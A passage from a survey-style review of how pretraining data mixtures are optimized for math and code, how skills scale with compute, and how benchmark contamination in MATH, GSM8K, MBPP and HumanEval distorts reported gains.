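RegMix assumes that small and large models rank mixtures in the same order, and its own test supports this up to 1 billion parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) also tested this in *Olmix*, the method used for Olmo 3. They found a correlation of only 0.73 between models with 1 million parameters and models with 1 billion, but about 0.9 when the small models had 15 million or more. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues found in the published RegMix code that its smallest model had closer to 15 million parameters. The RegMix team possibly did not count the parameters that represent individual tokens.

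A high correlation can also hide changes in the ranking of the best mixtures, which are the ones that matter. When Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures at several model sizes, the longest sequence that stayed in the same order contained only ten. Chen and colleagues got their best model with 1 billion parameters by moving the predicted optimum partway back towards the natural proportions of the data. A formula fitted to small models evidently becomes less reliable for more extreme mixtures.

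Optimized mixtures beat default ones in these tests. Ye and colleagues' model reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the training steps. Chen and colleagues report that their best mixture needed about a third as many steps as the natural proportions. The best method is harder to identify, because new methods usually do best in their authors' own comparisons. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced inconsistent results among earlier methods to inaccurate estimates of the coefficients.

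A mixture chosen for one dataset may also not suit another. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a test in which a model with 684 million parameters was trained on a different dataset using Ye and colleagues' mixture weights. It predicted code and research papers better than a model trained with a rival method's weights, but it was worse on web pages and books. Its perplexity on books was 45.1, compared with 39.2 for the other model.

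### Separate mixtures for mathematics and code

The newest work searches for a different mixture for each ability. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divides a corpus of 416 billion tokens into 40 domains: 24 web topics, one mathematical corpus and 15 programming languages. Earlier methods mostly draw random mixtures around the corpus's natural proportions. With many domains, these mixtures are so similar that the proxies' scores hardly differ. In LinMix, nearly every domain is either absent from a proxy's training data or present at its maximum permitted share, which makes each domain's effect easier to measure.

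The team optimized one mixture for HellaSwag, one for short Python problems (MBPP) and one for GSM8K, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The table shows each model's percentage correct on its target test and on a related test that the team did not use in the search.

| Method | HellaSwag | PIQA | MBPP | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 63.2 | 76.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
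| RegMix | 65.9 | 77.5 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Olmix | 66.7 | 78.3 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 29.4 | 20.2 |
| LinMix | 69.6 | 78.2 | 44.4 | 28.0 | 33.7 | 26.6 |

The best mixture for HellaSwag contained less mathematics and code than the natural proportions, which agrees with the losses on HellaSwag in several of the pretraining experiments. The best mixture for MBPP favored programming languages and web pages about software, and the one for GSM8K favored mathematics and science. These results suggest that data from the same field as the benchmark, or a closely related one, helps most.

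RegMix produced similar mixtures for all three targets, and its mathematics mixture scored lower on GSM8K than an unoptimized mixture. A method that predicts the loss on web pages well can still fail badly for mathematics. Baniecki and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, though an eight-point drop on GSM8K probably is not. The table gives each mixture's results only on tests close to its target, so it does not show how much the mathematics mixture lowered common-sense scores.

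Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, added model size to the formula. They worked on mid-training, with separate shares for English, Chinese, knowledge (textbooks and reference works), code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models that use up to 150 million parameters per token, and tested it on one that uses 1.2 billion of its 55 billion parameters per token. Their mixture averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the best mixture chosen by hand and 52.6% for the closest rival formula.

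About three-quarters of the gain over the hand-chosen mixture came from GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, which together make up 45% of the average. The MMLU score rose by only 0.4 points. The mixture from the search mainly improved mathematics and programming without lowering scores elsewhere, which is useful but is not evidence of broad transfer.

According to the fitted formula, the best shares of mathematics and code fall as models get larger, while the best share of knowledge data rises. This counts against giving larger models more code on the grounds that they have more room for facts, since that room also lets them gain more from extra factual text. However, the trend is a prediction based on a narrow range of data. At each model size, Li and colleagues tried one reference mixture and ten variants, each of which raised or lowered a single share by a fifth of its value. *Can Small Training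 Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a mathematical proof that the best ratio of factual to web data can shift considerably with model size, but it does not cite a measurement in large models.

### Knowledge needs parameters and code needs data

Such shifts occur partly because knowledge and programming benefit from different ways of dividing the same compute between parameters and tokens. Training a model with p parameters on t tokens takes roughly 6 × p × t arithmetic operations. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, or one with 250 million parameters on 4 billion tokens. The combination with the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

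In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. At a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens than the best model for programming tasks. At the smallest budget, the team also varied the share of each kind of data and found that knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the shares were equal. They suggest that facts are harder to compress because a model has to store each one, whereas code follows recurring patterns.

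The best mixture for a small model trained for a long time may therefore differ from the best one for a large model trained briefly, even if both use the same compute. The result may not apply to mathematics, because Roberts and colleagues used code to represent reasoning in general and did not test mathematics separately.

### When text runs out

The formulas treat the thousandth token of a domain like the first, but good text is limited. As Chen and colleagues report, Muennighoff and others found that a model can train on the same data up to four times with almost no loss of quality, after which repetition becomes less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore add a limit to their search:

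r(j) ≤ k × N(j) / R

Here N(j) is the number of available tokens in domain j, R is the total training budget, and k is the largest permitted number of passes. A developer with 1 trillion tokens of good prose, a budget of 6 trillion and a limit of four passes can fill at most two-thirds of the budget with prose. Other data has to fill the rest, and code is an obvious candidate because so much of it exists. Code then only has to be more useful than a fifth or sixth pass over the same prose, whereas in the fixed-budget experiments it had to be more useful than fresh text. A high share of code in a very long training run may therefore reflect a shortage of prose.

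Technical text can be the scarce data instead. When Chen and colleagues searched for the best mixture of web topics, loosening the limit on repetition increased the share of pages about software development and reduced the share of literature. Under a tight limit, literature had apparently taken space that would otherwise have gone to more useful pages. The team judged mixtures by 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and common sense, so "useful" here partly means useful for programming.

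### What the target leaves out

Every search for the best mixture depends on the chosen target. When Roberts and colleagues increased code relative to factual text, the loss rose steadily on two sets of ordinary web pages but fell steadily on a set of programs. A search guided by the web pages would therefore remove as much code as possible, while one guided by the programs would keep adding it. At the smallest budget, the choice of validation text also changed the estimated best model size by up to almost 50%. The 25% code share that Aryabumi and colleagues recommended similarly depended on their decision to average reasoning and knowledge scores.

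Most searches also measure how well a small model predicts a correct answer, not whether it can work one out. The mid-training studies found that scores before reinforcement learning do not reliably predict scores afterwards, so a search could reject a mixture that would have given good results after that stage. Researchers could include reinforcement learning in the search, but they would have to run it on every proxy model, and models with 30 million parameters are far too small to learn long reasoning.

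The choice of domains also limits a search, because it can only adjust the proportions of categories that someone has already separated. Baniecki and colleagues divided code by programming language, and Ye and colleagues treated GitHub as a single domain. Neither search could show whether a model would do better with fewer standalone programs and more explained code, the distinction that Zhao and colleagues consider most important for reasoning.

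## How test questions in the training data distort the results

Adding mathematics or code to a training mixture also adds some of the questions that researchers later use as tests. A model may then score higher because it has already seen the answers, and researchers who compare models trained with and without the added data will mistake the higher score for better reasoning. Repeating the experiment does not correct this error, because the training data contains the same leaked questions in every run.

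Mathematics and code tests are especially likely to end up in training data because test writers and corpus builders use the same sources. Wang and colleagues, for example, found some of the MATH problems in the competition books, forum posts and web pages they had collected for MathPile. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that GitHub repositories sometimes store test problems together with the official solutions. The crowd workers who wrote MBPP, a set of short Python problems, were free to consult the internet, and nobody filtered out questions they had copied from websites. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leak detector flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test problems.

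Training data can also resemble a test without copying it. MATH includes training problems that anyone may use, and these are similar to its test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematical model, acknowledges possible contamination for this reason. When developers generate thousands of variations on old competition problems, as they did for Olmo 3, some may resemble test problems even more closely.

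### How researchers look for leaks

| Method | What counts as a match | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line hashes | A line of training text is identical to a line of the test | Any change in wording, symbols or line breaks |
| Overlapping sequences | The texts share, for example, 13 words or 50 characters in a row | Paraphrases and translations; it also flags different questions with the same answer options |
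| Embedding similarity | The texts have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | Paraphrases if the threshold is high; if it is low, it flags unrelated questions on the same topic |
| Completing a truncated question | The model reproduces the missing part | Questions the model saw only in paraphrase; it can also complete a predictable question it never saw |

A hash is a short code computed from a line, which makes it quick to compare billions of lines. The first three methods require the training data, so outsiders who have only the finished model have to use the fourth.

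*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that paraphrased test questions can pass a standard filter and still inflate scores. The researchers had a language model reword test questions until a check for overlapping sequences no longer flagged them. For instance, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". After fine-tuning on the reworded questions, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. This is a worst case, since the model trained on a version of every question.

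Yang and colleagues propose a two-step search instead. It uses embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test question, then uses a strong language model to check whether any of them rephrases the question.

### The MathPile audit

Wang and colleagues used line hashes to check MathPile against six mathematics tests. They found 23 questions from MATH and two from the technical subjects of MMLU, all without answers, and removed them before training. The same search of OpenWebMath found 195 occurrences of MATH questions and 65 of MMLU questions.

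MATH has 5,000 test questions. If the 195 occurrences were all different questions, and a model learned the answer to each, the leaks would raise its score by at most 3.9 points (195 / 5,000). That is nearly twice the two-point gain the team reported from training on textbooks. The realistic figure is lower because many of the 195 were repeats, and a model that already solves 10% of MATH would probably have solved about 20 of the questions anyway. But exact matching misses reworded copies, so the number of leaked questions could be much higher.

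This evidence makes the textbook gain uncertain but doesn't show that leaks produced it. The model solved 101 more questions after training on textbooks, and the team had already removed the exact copies. For leaks to explain the whole gain, the search must have missed more than four times as many questions as it found in all of MathPile. That is possible if most leaks are paraphrases.

Larger gains are less likely to be explained by test questions in the training data. Llemma's training data included OpenWebMath, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained 13.5 points on MATH, more than three times what the detected copies of test questions could account for.

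### New questions in the style of GSM8K

The most direct check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 word problems written by people without help from a language model.

If the new problems were harder, every model would seem to have memorized the old ones, so the team checked in several ways how well the two sets matched. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets.

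Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's smaller models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k.

To find out whether leaks caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract reports this figure as r², but the analysis reports it as the correlation itself, which means the relationship is weaker than the abstract implies.) One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have used training data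 that resembled the test, or chosen the version of the model that scored best on it.

The Llemma models were an exception. They assigned high probability to the GSM8K text, and their training data contained a few of its questions, but they scored about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. This is good evidence that Llemma's gains from mathematical text were real.

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on altered GSM8K questions instead of new ones. Logical errors were 6 points more common on the altered questions for Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B, and about 1 point for Qwen2.5 7B. Phi-3 Mini did slightly better on the altered questions, so a model family that does badly on one check does not always do badly on another.

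### What Qwen2.5 remembers

Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen models, whose training data is not public. Wu and colleagues therefore gave several models the first part of each test question and asked them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly when given the first 60%. MATH-500 is the set of 500 MATH problems that many studies use.

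| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, including the number 2²⁴, which no one could guess from the fragment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The contrast with their results on tests released after the models is strong evidence that the Qwen models had trained on MATH problems. However, a longer fragment can make the rest of a question predictable. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, even Llama completed three of the 30.

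These results could explain a puzzling experiment. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, in percentage points, from a starting score of 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
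| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the faulty rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, faulty rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

Random rewards can have an effect because a safeguard in the training method limits how far an update can move a token's probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If the probability passes a limit, the random rewards tend to move it back. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so its probability can be moved back from either one. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so its probability can only be moved back up from the lower limit. Random rewards therefore make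 the model even more likely to produce what it was already very likely to produce.

Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards raised Qwen's score by 21.4 points. Wu and colleagues think the gain comes mostly from memorized answers. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Before the training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share of answers using code above 90%. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, a model that always wrote code would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the improvement.

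Formatting probably accounts for some of the rest. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) asks why the model scored so low at first if it already knew the answers. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores before reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without that format.

To test the memory explanation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems. This result fits the memory explanation but does not prove it, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and a habit that helps with algebra may not help with multiplying fractions.

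The question remains open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem, so random rewards can affect a model even when the training prompts contain no real questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites work that found gains in models other than Qwen and argued that the one-sided push is too small to matter. The review concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

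Memorization may also explain some of the transfer results from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3, so training Qwen3-4B-Base on science, logic or puzzles may have raised its MATH score partly by bringing out remembered answers rather than mathematical skill. Gains on LiveCodeBench or GPQA-Diamond after training on mathematics are harder to explain this way.

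### Programs that already exist

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for the official solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They first looked for passages that needed few edits to match a solution. They then ran the 500 closest passages through a plagiarism detector for programming classes, which ignores variable names and layout.

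Each method caught copies that the other missed. For example, one file contained a commented-out solution that the detector scored 0 out of 100 for similarity and the edit count scored 91. Counting only perfect matches on either measure, the team found 12.2% of the HumanEval solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The Stack contained these copies even though its builders had already filtered out text that matched the tests.

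The HumanEval score of StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, fell from 30.5% to 22.6% when problems that perfectly matched its training data were removed. Those problems may have been easier. On MBPP, easiness does not seem to explain StarCoderBase's advantage on the problems it had seen, because models trained on the Pile generally did worse on them. Riddell and colleagues found that removing the overlap did not change the ranking of the three models they compared, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports rankings that differ between contaminated and uncontaminated tests.

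Training data can match a test solution even when the test question has not leaked. In one MBPP problem, the task is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the official solution compares the length of the list with the length of the set of its values. The Stack contains the same comparison in a function about graphs. Any experienced Python programmer might write that line, and it is useful for a model to learn.

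The overlap is large enough to matter for the removal experiments. With pure code, the dense 5-billion-parameter model solved 39 more of HumanEval's 164 problems. If the training code contained as many HumanEval solutions as the Stack does, 31 problems would have had a perfect match in the training data. Some of the gain could therefore come from memorized solutions, though the model would probably have solved some of the matched problems anyway.

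Mid-training mixtures now contain many problems and solutions written by language models, and this text can include test questions too. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model.

### Equivalent questions in different words

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search for such leaks, using the public training data of Olmo 3. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, first with embeddings and then with a language model as judge.

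Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test. The Olmo developers have since corrected this.

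Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test's questions and testing it on both halves. MuSR contains questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, half in training | MuSR, other half | MBPP, half in training | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
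| None | not given | 66.0 | not given | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | not given | 68.6 | not given | 48.8 |

The model improved as much on MuSR questions missing from the training data as on those included. It did not improve on another set of detective stories, though its score there was close to chance from the start. The team calls this shallow generalization, because the model gets better at one test but not at the wider skill. Part of the gain may come from the solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote.

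The upper limit of 3.9 points calculated for OpenWebMath assumes that a leaked question helps a model answer only that question. If it also helps with similar questions, the effect could be larger.

The team also tested a more realistic number of duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes over the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained without duplicates. Four duplicates is realistic for any one question, but all 125 questions had them, so duplicates made up 5% of the data.

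Contamination is hard to separate from learning in the MBPP results. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had learned some Python that was useful beyond one test. One duplicate from the Olmo data is a function that flattens a nested list, and a good programming corpus should contain such functions. Every MBPP problem has a duplicate, but this may be more because the problems are basic than because the data was collected carelessly.

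*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses a wider definition of contamination, which includes fragments of solutions and online discussions that point towards an answer. Under this definition, almost any good teaching material on a subject would count.

### Tests written after training

Runwal and colleagues tested two of the models they trained for *PRISM* on the 2026 AIME, which appeared after training had finished, so the models could not have memorized its questions. During reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3's score rose from about 33% to 37%, and Mistral-Small's rose from about 30% to 38%.

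These increases are weak evidence by themselves. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so they amount to about one more problem solved for Granite and two or three for Mistral-Small. The starting scores are more informative, because they show what the models could do after mid-training alone:

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025, base model | AIME 2024 and 2025, after mid-training | AIME 2026, after mid-training |
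|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.4% | 32.6% | about 33% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.8% | 30.1% | about 30% |

Both models did as well on the 2026 contest as they did on average in 2024 and 2025. If memorized answers had produced much of the gain on the older contests, the 2026 scores should have been clearly lower, unless that year's problems were easier. *PRISM* gives no 2026 scores for the base models, but they solved almost none of the 2024 and 2025 problems, so they are unlikely to have solved a third of the 2026 problems.

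This rules out memorized answers as the main cause of the gain, but it does not show that the models reason better in general. The AIME keeps the same format and favors the same topics every year, so for a model trained on thousands of competition problems, the 2026 problems are new questions of a familiar kind, like the half of MuSR left out of training. Human contestants also prepare with old papers, and their results are legitimate, but a good AIME result does not prove that a student can analyze a contract. To support the broader claim, researchers would need new tests in subjects far from the added data.

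New tests also age quickly. AIME 2025 was clean for Qwen2.5, but models trained in 2026 may well have seen its problems.

### Which findings are most exposed

Small differences on old mathematics tests are the least trustworthy, particularly when the mixtures being compared contain different mathematical text. The MathPile textbook gain is one example. Rankings of mathematical corpora are another, since one corpus could lead by a few points on MATH because it contains more of the test. The higher MATH scores of models trained without pure code are also less trustworthy, because the extra mathematics in their training data may have included leaked problems.

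Leaked test questions are less likely to distort a comparison when every model trains on the same mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* trained one model first on code and another first on general text, then trained both on the same mathematical corpus. Leaks in that corpus cannot easily explain why the model trained on code first did better, but leaks in the code still could, since repositories also contain mathematics problems.

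Test questions in the training data are less likely to distort results on unrelated tasks, because a corpus of equations or source code is unlikely to contain many questions about social situations or law. A broad average such as MMLU is only partly protected, because the 65 occurrences in OpenWebMath came from its technical subjects, where mathematical training also raises scores most.

Leaked test questions in the added data are a poor explanation for a drop in scores, because leaks raise scores. If a model trained on more code does worse on factual questions, leaks in the code can only have made the drop look smaller. But when code replaces web pages, some of the drop could be misleading, because removing the pages may also remove copies of the test questions. Petty and colleagues avoided this problem in their additive experiments, which added code without removing text, and general knowledge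 still declined.
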